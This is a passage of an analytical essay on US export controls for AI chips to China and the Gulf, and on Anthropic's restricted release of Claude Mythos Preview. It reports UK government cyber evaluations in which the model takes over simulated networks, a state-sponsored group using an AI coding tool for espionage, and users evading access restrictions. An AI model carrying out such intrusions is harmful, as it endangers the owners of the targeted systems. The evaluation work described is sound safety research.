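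In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report published by CNA. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, the chips would be worth about $16 billion. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H200) for the quarter ending on 25 October, which at that price is about 89,000 chips. Kessler's July statement also covered Hong Kong, so almost all the chips would have had to arrive after it. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, or one of the figures is wrong.

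Prices are clearer evidence that the shortage came from government policy and not from weak demand. By late October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. Chinese companies were paying this much for a chip that their government could have let in. Because the refusal was expensive, it gave American observers some evidence of how much Chinese leaders valued self-reliance, although companies bore most of the cost, as with US controls.

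On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that she gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before, after revelations about his relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities have linked to Chinese intelligence (China denies that she is a spy). One market analyst thought Nvidia wanted to reassure American regulators. But Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, pointed out that China had already refused most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's August forecast had already assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China.

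A company decided to end the shipments, so that decision alone is weak evidence that US policy had changed. Chinese officials may have doubted that the decision was separate from US policy, because the US government had just restricted rented chips as well.

### What Americans expected China to conclude

American supporters of the sales argued that a ban would give Huawei the Chinese market. Nvidia said blocking all exports had harmed US national and economic security and helped only foreign competitors. Kessler said controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

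Rhodium Group calls this approach a "sliding scale", because the United States would permit better chips as Huawei's improved. It calls the Biden policy "freeze in place", because it set a fixed limit and let the gap grow. Supporters of the sliding scale hoped that Chinese developers would find Nvidia's chips so much better and easier to use that they would see no point in switching. The approach also depended on the Chinese government not interfering with those developers' choice of chips.

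The Chinese government had watched the United States ban the H20, allow it and then explain that the ban had been a bargaining move. A buyer with this experience would want a second supplier even if it trusted the current offer. The sliding scale also gives China a reason to support Huawei, because if the United States sells better chips whenever Huawei improves, China gets better chips from both countries.

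Opponents said the H200 would speed China's military modernisation and erode the US lead in AI. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January rule would allow China to buy nearly a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories would make in 2026. They also doubt that the United States could check who used the chips once they were in China. Khaleej Times cites Reuters reporting that a Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US export blacklist, which gives some support to that doubt. Critics also objected to the weaker H20 because inference chips would help China use AI throughout its factories and logistics.

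Many opponents also expected Chinese leaders to conclude that pressure works. Biden's officials had insisted that technology controls were not open to negotiation. Rhodium Group wrote that after July 2025, China had shown that its hold over critical minerals could win concessions on those controls, and might as well ask for more.

Allied governments were another audience. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, complained that US policy had been "inconsistent and mercurial" and that American partners such as Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands need a stable policy to follow. It also argued that better algorithms and smuggling had made chips a much weaker point of control, so it did not simply side with the opponents of sales. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, noted a split between a White House that thought it could only shape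 China's rise and a Congress that still wanted to deny China technology. That split gave Chinese buyers another reason to doubt that the licences would last.

In July 2025, Rhodium Group predicted that talk of addicting China to American chips would strengthen the officials in Beijing who wanted self-reliance. That was closer to what happened than the assumption in much of the American debate that China would gladly take the chips.

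### Goodwill, money, weakness or dependence

The H200 decision can be read partly as a sign of goodwill. Trump approved the sale soon after a truce, and the chip was better than anything China could make. A government determined to hold back all Chinese computing would have been unlikely to offer it. But the administration kept Blackwell chips off the market, charged 25% and justified the sale mainly by its benefits to American industry. In November 2026 Trump still said that he wanted to sell China only less advanced chips. The offer is therefore better evidence that the US wasn't trying to hold back all Chinese computing than that it wanted to be friendly.

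A commercial motive explains the 15% and 25% payments and fits Huang's long lobbying campaign. Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance to comment on the proposed licence conditions, then passed their views to US officials, according to a congressional summary of testimony by the company's lawyer. If the 25% tariff applied to the full $27,000 price, the government would collect about $6 billion on 900,000 chips, a modest sum for the US Treasury, though the sales would matter more to Nvidia. Profit cannot explain why the government excluded Blackwell chips, which would have earned far more.

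The timing of both decisions supports the idea that the United States gave way under pressure. It reversed its position on the H20 while American manufacturers needed Chinese magnets, and Lutnick connected the two. Chinese officials could also have noticed that they discouraged purchases of the H20 in the summer and were offered a much better chip in December. That does not prove that their refusal led to the offer, but it would have encouraged anyone who thought that holding out worked. On the other hand, the United States kept its main controls on chipmaking machines, which matter more to China's self-reliance than the chips do.

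Their survival also fits the dependence reading, which has the most direct support. Lutnick stated the aim of making China dependent, and Kessler later restated it more politely. Tom's Hardware reports that other officials thought H200 sales could slow China's drive for independence without giving up the American lead. A seller that wants a dependent customer would sell it good chips, withhold the machines for making its own, and improve the offer when a local competitor caught up. The United States did all three in 2025, though it was also seeking money and minerals.

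### What protecting Huawei would explain

China's refusals do not show which of these readings its leaders believed. Chinese officials would have known that every H200 sold was a sale lost to Huawei or Cambricon, whether they thought the offer was entirely friendly, that Trump only wanted money, or that he had lost his nerve. Leaders who only wanted to protect their own chipmakers would ration American chips almost as readily as leaders who suspected a plot to make China dependent, so the rationing is weak evidence of that suspicion.

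The details of the rationing are consistent with industrial protection. CNA cites a report that officials would approve limited numbers of H200s for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and wanted companies to prefer Chinese chips for inference. A requirement to buy domestic chips alongside American ones would serve the same purpose. Tang and Tran conclude that the H200 may serve China as a "temporary bridge" while its own factories expand, and that the sales do not appear to be changing its plans. The December offer of H200s also helps test how much Lutnick's insult mattered, because no comparable remark accompanied it and the Chinese government still kept most of the chips out.

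The aim of protecting domestic chipmakers explains the backdoor inquiry less well, and it does not explain why the August 2025 guidance was strictest for government work. A ministry that cared only about Huawei's sales would have had little reason to single out sensitive users. The inquiry and the guidance suggest some real distrust of American hardware, though Chinese officials could distrust the hardware without believing that the United States wanted China to depend on it.

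Chinese officials have said little in public that shows how they interpret US chip offers. On 23 November 2026, a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether China was negotiating to buy less advanced American chips. The spokesman said only that China had already made its position on US export controls clear, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Another Nvidia product may offer a better test of the Chinese government's aims. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards for more than $35 billion. These cards are less powerful than the H200 and comply with US rules. If the government allows them to be imported in bulk while the H200s stay in Hong Kong, protecting the home market cannot be its only aim.

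## Chips for the Gulf states and the ranking of allies

While Chinese regulators were keeping American chips out, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) was trying to get as many as it could. To win access, its leading AI company gave up its Chinese investments and promised to remove its Chinese equipment, so the recipient was sending a signal too. Other governments could compare their own access with the UAE's, much as Cold War governments compared deliveries of tanks and jets.

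### G42 gives up Huawei

The UAE's national security adviser oversees G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). In 2023 G42 reached an understanding with the US Commerce Department to scale back its presence in China, according to a Bloomberg report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024). G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides." In February 2024 the company announced it would sell its Chinese holdings, including a stake in ByteDance estimated at $100 million, according to Total Telecom's *Microsoft pours $1.5bn into Emirati AI amid US-China power struggle*.

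On 16 April Microsoft said it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to remove Huawei hardware from its AI systems. Both companies also committed to security standards under what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, announced in *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in Abu Dhabi's G42 to Accelerate AI Development* (2024).

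G42 had something to gain, but it also had reason to fear sanctions. One US lawmaker had called for them over the company's alleged links to Chinese businesses, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft invests US$1.5 billion in UAE’s G42 in pivot from China* (2024).

The White House later said it liked the investment because it got Huawei out of the way (Lim 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*). To a Chinese official, this could sound like an admission that the United States was using its chips and cloud services to take customers from Chinese companies. But American officials also feared that Huawei equipment could give Chinese intelligence access to G42's systems, and they would have wanted it removed even if they had no interest in Huawei's sales. The remark is therefore weaker evidence of containment than Sullivan's speech about keeping the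 largest possible lead.

### Three tiers of countries

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended chip licensing worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. The limits below use Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, as the unit.

| Tier | Countries | Main limits |
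|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and Germany | No national limit on chips |
| Middle | Most of the world, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, India, the UAE and Saudi Arabia | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, or twice that if its government signed a technology agreement with the United States |
| Third | China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | BIS would normally refuse a licence |

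Small orders, up to about 1,700 chips a year for each buyer, did not count towards the middle tier's limit, and companies that met strict security standards could apply for a separate allowance of up to about 320,000 chips over two years. A cloud company based in the first tier could obtain general approval to build abroad, but it could put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. Percentage caps like this served one of the rule's aims, to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

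The first tier included only ten of the European Union's 27 members. Nineteen NATO members were in the middle tier, including Poland, which hosts American troops. In Spindel's terms this was a downgrade, because these countries had been buying the same chips without a licence.

Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the European commissioners for technology and trade, said on the day of the announcement that they were concerned about the limits on some member states. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, also objected. Few middle-tier countries were then planning data centres that needed 50,000 AI chips, so the ranking itself probably caused much of the offence. The drafters may have meant only that some countries had weaker safeguards against smuggling, but governments could easily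 read a published list as a list of America's friends.

China's commerce ministry protested too, saying the rule interfered with other countries' normal trade with China. This protest, like those over the 2022 controls, is weak evidence of what China's leaders believed.

### The withdrawal of May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave exporters 120 days before they had to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, two days before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Kessler, the bureau's head, told enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2025). The Commerce Department called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to hold back American innovation. It also accepted the allies' complaint about what the ranking implied, saying the rule would have damaged relations with dozens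 of countries by reducing them to second-tier status.

The administration had another reason to act that week. Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on 13 May and went on to the UAE, where he was negotiating a sale of hundreds of thousands of chips. The rule capped the UAE at 50,000 chips, or 100,000 with an agreement, so a sale that large would have needed special approvals.

BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but this did not repeal it. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026, according to WilmerHale. For 18 months, then, Polish officials could see that the United States had stopped applying their country's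 lower rank but had left it in the regulations.

### Announcements and deliveries in the Gulf

On 15 May 2025, Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would use 5 gigawatts of electricity, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first gigawatt includes Stargate UAE, which G42 is building with American companies. Saudi Arabia was making similar plans through Humain, a government-backed AI company.

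The plans were much larger than the licences that followed, as Hancock (2026) shows in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5-gigawatt campus; preliminary agreement for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips | Humain's plan to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips; a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk |
| Licensed in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips for Humain |
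| Progress by late 2026 | First batch delivered by 8 May, quantity undisclosed; first 200 megawatts due to start operating in 2026 | First phase of a plan for about 27,000 chips due to start in the fourth quarter |

Humain announced its 600,000-chip plan only hours before the licence, which covered less than 6% of that number. Its later plan for about 27,000 chips included up to 84 megawatts of capacity, or roughly 3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, G42's 35,000 chips would use about 110 megawatts, just over half of the campus's first 200 megawatts and about 2% of the full 5 gigawatts. (G42 also expected chips from AMD and Cerebras, another American chipmaker, and US companies building there could obtain their own.)

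Deliveries took longer than G42 expected. In January 2026 Xiao said the first chips would arrive within two months, according to Il Denaro's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA*. The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) reported that Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, confirmed on 8 May that a first batch had arrived but did not say how large it was. In late October the first 200 megawatts were still only "expected" to operate that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

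A rival that relied on the announcements would therefore have greatly overestimated the Gulf's computing power and the US commitment. The presidents could unveil a campus without shipping any chips, while the licences showed how many the US government was then prepared to release.

The licences required the UAE to give security assurances and set up a "Regulated Technology Environment" under joint oversight with the United States, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026). G42 said it had already installed safeguards against diverting the chips or giving outsiders unauthorised remote access. The UAE also promised to match its AI investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure, according to Dawn's *US eases export restrictions on UAE* (2026). The security conditions address the risk that China might obtain or use the chips, whereas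 the investment condition is closer to a payment for access to them.

### The UAE moves up the list

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members receive the most favourable treatment under US export rules. The UAE had previously been in two groups subject to restrictions on missile, chemical and biological technology. Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026) says the old classification "sent a mixed signal" because it treated a close security partner as a serious smuggling risk.

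BIS gave its reasons in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It cited decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's "key role" in the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that had begun in February, its trade with the United States and its investments of more than $1 trillion there. It also praised the UAE's own export controls. Only that last reason directly concerned keeping technology from leaking, while the others rewarded the UAE for being a useful partner.

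The war helps explain the timing of the promotion, but not the 2025 agreement or licences, which preceded the war. Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested a less flattering explanation, saying that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. Trump's financial disclosures listed $263 million from selling a stake in the company, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026). This does not establish that the investment led to the chip approvals, but it gives other governments reason to doubt that military cooperation alone would earn them the same treatment.

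The new status was also narrower than many headlines suggested. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* notes that BIS still has to approve recipients by name. The UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies could now receive AI chips without a licence, but other buyers there still needed one. G42 and Core42 had 270 days, until 6 April 2027, to become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval to stay on the list, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*.

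### How other governments might read the promotion

*Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026), an article in the Emirati newspaper Gulf News, presented the UAE as the first Arab country with "trusted" status from the US. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* noted that neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia had it.

Israel's absence from A:5 is poor evidence that the United States trusted it less with AI chips, or that Israeli leaders felt slighted. BIS was enforcing its chip licence requirement only for certain groups of countries, and it exempted members of A:5 and of another favoured group, A:6. Israel is in A:6, so Israeli companies could already buy the chips without a licence, while most companies in the UAE could not. Saudi Arabia had more reason for envy, since it had neither exemption.

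India had been in the US export-control group A:5 since 2018, but the AI Diffusion Rule still put it in the middle tier. According to ServerNews, the UAE used India as a precedent when it lobbied for better treatment, because the United States had named India a major defence partner in 2016. The United States gave the UAE a similar title in 2024. This shows how one country's rank can shape another's expectations.

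European governments could see that the UAE had joined a group of mostly NATO members and other allies. Freifeld reports that it was the only member outside the multilateral export-control regimes, the agreements through which governments coordinate limits on sensitive goods. A government that had worked for years to meet those regimes' standards might conclude that a war and a large investment fund mattered as much as meeting them. But the European commissioners' objections in 2025 concerned limits on EU member states, so they don't show how Europe interpreted the Gulf agreements.

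While American concerns were delaying chips for the UAE, Huawei tried to sell it Chinese ones, according to ServerNews. Huawei evidently thought it might win the UAE back as a customer, but its sales effort does not show what Chinese leaders thought the United States was trying to do. They could have seen the American sales as a plan to shut Chinese suppliers out of the Gulf, or as an opportunity if Chinese companies could rent the chips once they were installed.

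### A withdrawn draft and Pax Silica

BIS had promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule with something simpler. On 26 February 2026 it sent the White House a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" for review, then withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described the plan as a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, say the draft would have further restricted chip sales around the world. They cite a former official who thought the withdrawal reflected divisions within the administration. If so, the withdrawal gave foreign governments little evidence of a settled American view on which countries to trust.

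The State Department was meanwhile using group membership to show which countries it trusted. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of everything from minerals to chips and AI systems. Its early members included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Israel. The UAE joined in January 2026. When the UAE's first chips later arrived, Jacob Helberg, the US official leading the project, called the country a "great American ally".

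India was not among the first members, though it joined in February 2026. Jairam Ramesh, a leader of the opposition Congress party, linked its initial absence to worsening relations between Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Ramesh had an obvious interest in blaming Modi, but his reaction shows how easily people can read a missing invitation as a political signal. Membership did not guarantee access to chips either, since the November 2026 rule added licence requirements for Singapore, along with three other Southeast Asian countries and Brazil.

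Chip access could depend on how a country regulates AI rather than on its political alignment. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed an agreement under which countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency certified their regulation of frontier AI. A country's rank would then depend on conduct that inspectors could check. China could in principle qualify too, but it would have to trust the inspectors and the states supplying the chips to treat it fairly.

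### What G42's sacrifice proved

Divestment was a smaller sacrifice for G42 than it sounds, because the company could sell its Chinese shares, and Microsoft's investment was 15 times the estimated value of the ByteDance stake. Replacing working Huawei equipment was more clearly a sunk cost, but the largest sacrifice was probably the loss of an alternative supplier. G42 announced its break with China in February 2024 and did not get its licence for GB300 chips until 21 months later. If the United States had refused, G42 would have had neither American chips nor an easy way back to Huawei. By accepting that risk, G42 credibly signalled that it wanted American technology more than Chinese technology.

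G42's removal of its Huawei equipment was much weaker evidence that it would keep American technology from China. A company that secretly planned to serve Chinese customers would also have wanted the best chips, and might have removed its Huawei equipment to get them. Suppose a company that would protect the chips had a 90% chance of removing the equipment, and one that would not had a 60% chance. An observer who initially thought G42 was 50% likely to be reliable should then raise that estimate only to 60%.

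Inspections and limits on remote users are more informative because they would hinder a company trying to serve banned customers. They are also what Quek calls installment costs, since the burden recurs every year. Becoming a US company would be even stronger evidence if it gave American authorities more power over G42's owners and records, but G42 can avoid that step by applying to BIS for approval. Al Otaiba's public claim that "we are not hedging" ties the UAE's hands a little, since a return to Huawei would now embarrass its government and endanger future chip supplies.

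The US government wanted more proof than the removal of Huawei equipment. The Trump administration added security conditions before it licensed the chips. Even after the UAE had helped in a war, the administration gave G42 only 270 days of licence-free access before a further test.

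## Claude Mythos Preview: a company holds back its strongest model

In April 2026 Anthropic, a private American company, announced a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. It warned that attackers could use the model to break into computer systems, and gave it only to selected organisations, much as the US government had chosen which Gulf companies could buy the best American chips. Other governments had to judge a model they could not try, and decide whether Anthropic was acting for itself or for the United States.

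### Who got the model, and on what terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview, to find and repair flaws in their own programs and in open-source ones. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The company said it had no plans to release the model generally but hoped to sell similarly strong models once it had safeguards to block dangerous output.

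Anthropic said that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Developers had already fixed both.

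Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for many flaws still awaiting repair. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it reveals nothing about the contents. After a flaw is repaired, Anthropic can publish the document, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the company had written the document by April. A company that had invented its findings would therefore risk exposure, though a matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw was serious or that the model found it unaided.

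On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic later limited two successors, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, to vetted organisations as well. In October it opened a three-tier programme through which security professionals could apply for access.

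### What the lost sales suggest

A company normally wants to sell its best model. If it turns customers away because the model is dangerous, the model must be capable enough to do harm. A company that was exaggerating would lose the same sales without preventing any real harm. The forgone revenue is a sunk cost that makes the claim about capability more believable than a press release alone would.

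The cost may have been small, however. Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $30 billion, so $100 million in credits equalled little more than one day's revenue. The credits also cost Anthropic only the computing power that partners used, not the list price. Anthropic may have given up much more revenue by keeping the model off the market, but nobody outside the company knows how many customers would have paid.

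The loss also depends on whether Anthropic had the chips to serve those customers. If its data centres were already full, selling Mythos would have displaced sales of other Claude models, so holding it back would have cost little. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes shortages of AI chips and memory across the industry. Claude also had a large outage on the day of the announcement, which could reflect a lack of capacity but could have had other causes.

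Publicity could also explain the decision. Woodward and Rogoyski say that warning about dangerous models is one way AI developers attract attention while raising enormous sums. Cyber Zen Heart, a Chinese technology commentator, noted that Anthropic would not let people use its strongest model but told them exactly how strong it was. If the announcement was partly advertising, Anthropic gave up sales partly in exchange for publicity.

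Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that Mythos is a major advance. If Anthropic would have a 40% chance of withholding a major advance and a 10% chance of withholding an ordinary model, its decision to withhold Mythos raises the analyst's estimate to 80%. If chip shortages and the appeal of publicity raise the chance of withholding an ordinary model to 25%, the estimate rises only to about 62%.

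In early June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, to the public, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. It kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners. A company without enough chips would have struggled to offer either version widely, so by June a shortage was probably not the main reason for restricting Mythos. Caution would explain why Anthropic held back only the version with fewer safeguards. A sceptic could reply that on 2 June, about a week before the release, Anthropic had written that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for general access to such abilities.

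### The British tests

Independent tests leave outsiders with less to infer about a model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, got early access to Mythos Preview. AISI had run cyber tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare the new model with older ones.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results from "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus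 4.6, averaged 16.

If a major advance would finish the exercise in 30% of attempts and an ordinary model in 5%, three successes in ten attempts are about 25 times as likely from a major advance as from an ordinary model. The analyst who was 62% confident that the model was a major advance should now be about 98% confident. The assumed rates are arbitrary, but they illustrate how much more an analyst can learn from a modest test than from a decision not to sell.

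AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated network that had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The improvement could be luck, because if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still have at least six of their nine combined successes about 18% of the time. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

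GPT-5.5, made by Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, finished The Last Ones three times in ten, matching the earlier version of Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the Glasswing partners had a stronger version, and some people thought Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5 because they had compared GPT-5.5 with the earlier one. A government that relied on the April results would have underestimated what the partners were using. GPT-5.5's score also supports Anthropic's June forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which would make any American lead over China look less durable.

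### Chinese readings of the restriction

Chinese technology writers mostly believed Anthropic's claims. *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes the mood as grudging esteem, even though some people in China call Claude "anti-China AI". GeekPark, a technology outlet, defended the decision to withhold the model. Its sister publication, Founder Park, was more cynical. It imagined Anthropic collecting "protection money" by announcing a danger and then selling the defence to companies whose values it approved of. It also worried that if developers stopped offering their best models publicly, companies with weaker ones would find it harder to learn from them. These writers were mainly discussing safety and business strategy, not an American plan to contain China.

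Other reactions concerned the threat from Mythos. Analysts at IDC China, a market research firm, called the model a significant danger to Chinese companies. By June, Chinese security firms and leading universities were developing AI agents and training specialists to counter AI-driven attacks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026). They would have had reason to do this whatever they thought of Anthropic's motives, because a model that can break into networks is dangerous even if its developer is sincerely cautious.

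In August unnamed people told Bloomberg that officials in Beijing saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. NDTV Profit's *China Is Getting More Anxious About Mythos Before Trump Meets Xi*, which carries the report, adds that China was planning no immediate action against Anthropic but was preparing possible sanctions in case the United States acted against Chinese AI companies.

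On 30 August Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, openly described US AI policy as containment, part of a wider effort to hold back China's technological rise. It argued that American "control" meant making China accept an order that American companies had partly defined, according to Perfil's *China fija condiciones para negociar sobre IA con EE.UU*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. It also called for both countries to agree on a line between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition", according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

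A month earlier, the same account had proposed its own tiered system, in which access to future models would depend on their power and risks. The account evidently accepted that some models should not go to everyone, but objected to Americans alone deciding who would get them.

In September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. He gave no example of an attack, according to *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026). Chen objected to what the models could do, so his statement is better evidence that Chinese officials took the capability seriously than that they saw the restriction as hostile. His job also gives him reason to emphasise foreign threats. He and Yuyuantantian wrote shortly before President Xi's visit to the United States on 24 September, when a tough public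 position could help China in negotiations.

Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, objected for a different reason. He wrote in a personal blog post that everyone should have cheap and open access to the best AI, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it (Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He feared that a few technology companies would control most resources, a worry that an American without access to Mythos could share.

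### A request in Singapore and a channel with Beijing

The US government also had access to Mythos Preview but China did not, according to Highload's *Китай хотів отримати доступ до Claude Mythos*, a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times report. At a meeting in Singapore organised by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic's delegates to give Beijing access, and they flatly refused.

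The request was unofficial, but governments often use such meetings to test an idea before raising it formally. It alarmed the White House National Security Council, and some US officials took it as further evidence that China would use any channel to obtain American AI. But a government that wanted to find flaws in its own software would have made the same request, and Glasswing existed to help organisations find such flaws. Anthropic had its own grounds for suspicion, having disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to spy on about 30 organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

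Highload also reports that the two governments were discussing a channel for their experts to exchange assessments of AI risks. US officials confirmed that AI and cybersecurity were on the agenda for President Trump's visit to Beijing, which began on 13 May. Mythos may have prompted the American interest in a channel, but the evidence is mostly that the visit came five weeks after Anthropic's announcement. GPT-5.5, another model with strong cyber abilities, had come out in the meantime. If Mythos did have this effect, its abilities are a more likely cause than Anthropic's refusal to sell it. At the end of August, the governments had still not announced a date for the AI talks they were expected to hold before the September summit.

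### Blocking a function and excluding a country

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra more narrowly when it began releasing the model in September 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber abilities under its own safety framework. OpenAI released a version that refuses advanced cyber requests and reserved the full functions for a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

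OpenAI could still sell the rest of the model, so it probably gave up proportionally less revenue than Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and that loss is weaker evidence about the reserved functions. But customers could try everything else the model did, and the published threshold gave outsiders some idea of what OpenAI thought the reserved functions could do.

Neither company's cyber restriction singled out China. Glasswing also excluded most American companies, so a Chinese company's absence from it is weak evidence of Anthropic's attitude to China. Anthropic's policy from autumn 2025 is much stronger evidence. Citing US national security, Anthropic barred companies whose ownership exposed them to control from countries where it does not offer its products, including China, wherever those companies operated. A Chinese-owned business in Singapore could therefore lose access while a locally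 owned one kept it.

Anthropic closes accounts that it suspects belong to people in China, but users there get around its checks with virtual private networks and foreign phone numbers and payment methods. The policy therefore did more to signal whom Anthropic distrusted than to keep people in China from using Claude.

Anthropic risked retaliation by openly naming China, but it had less to fear than most companies because it does not operate there, so Chinese sanctions would have done it little harm at first. It did give up Chinese-owned customers in other countries. BIS adopted an ownership test for its Entity List around the same time, on 29 September 2025. A Chinese official might suspect coordination, although the company and the government could have decided independently that foreign subsidiaries were an obvious loophole.

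### When a company looks like the state

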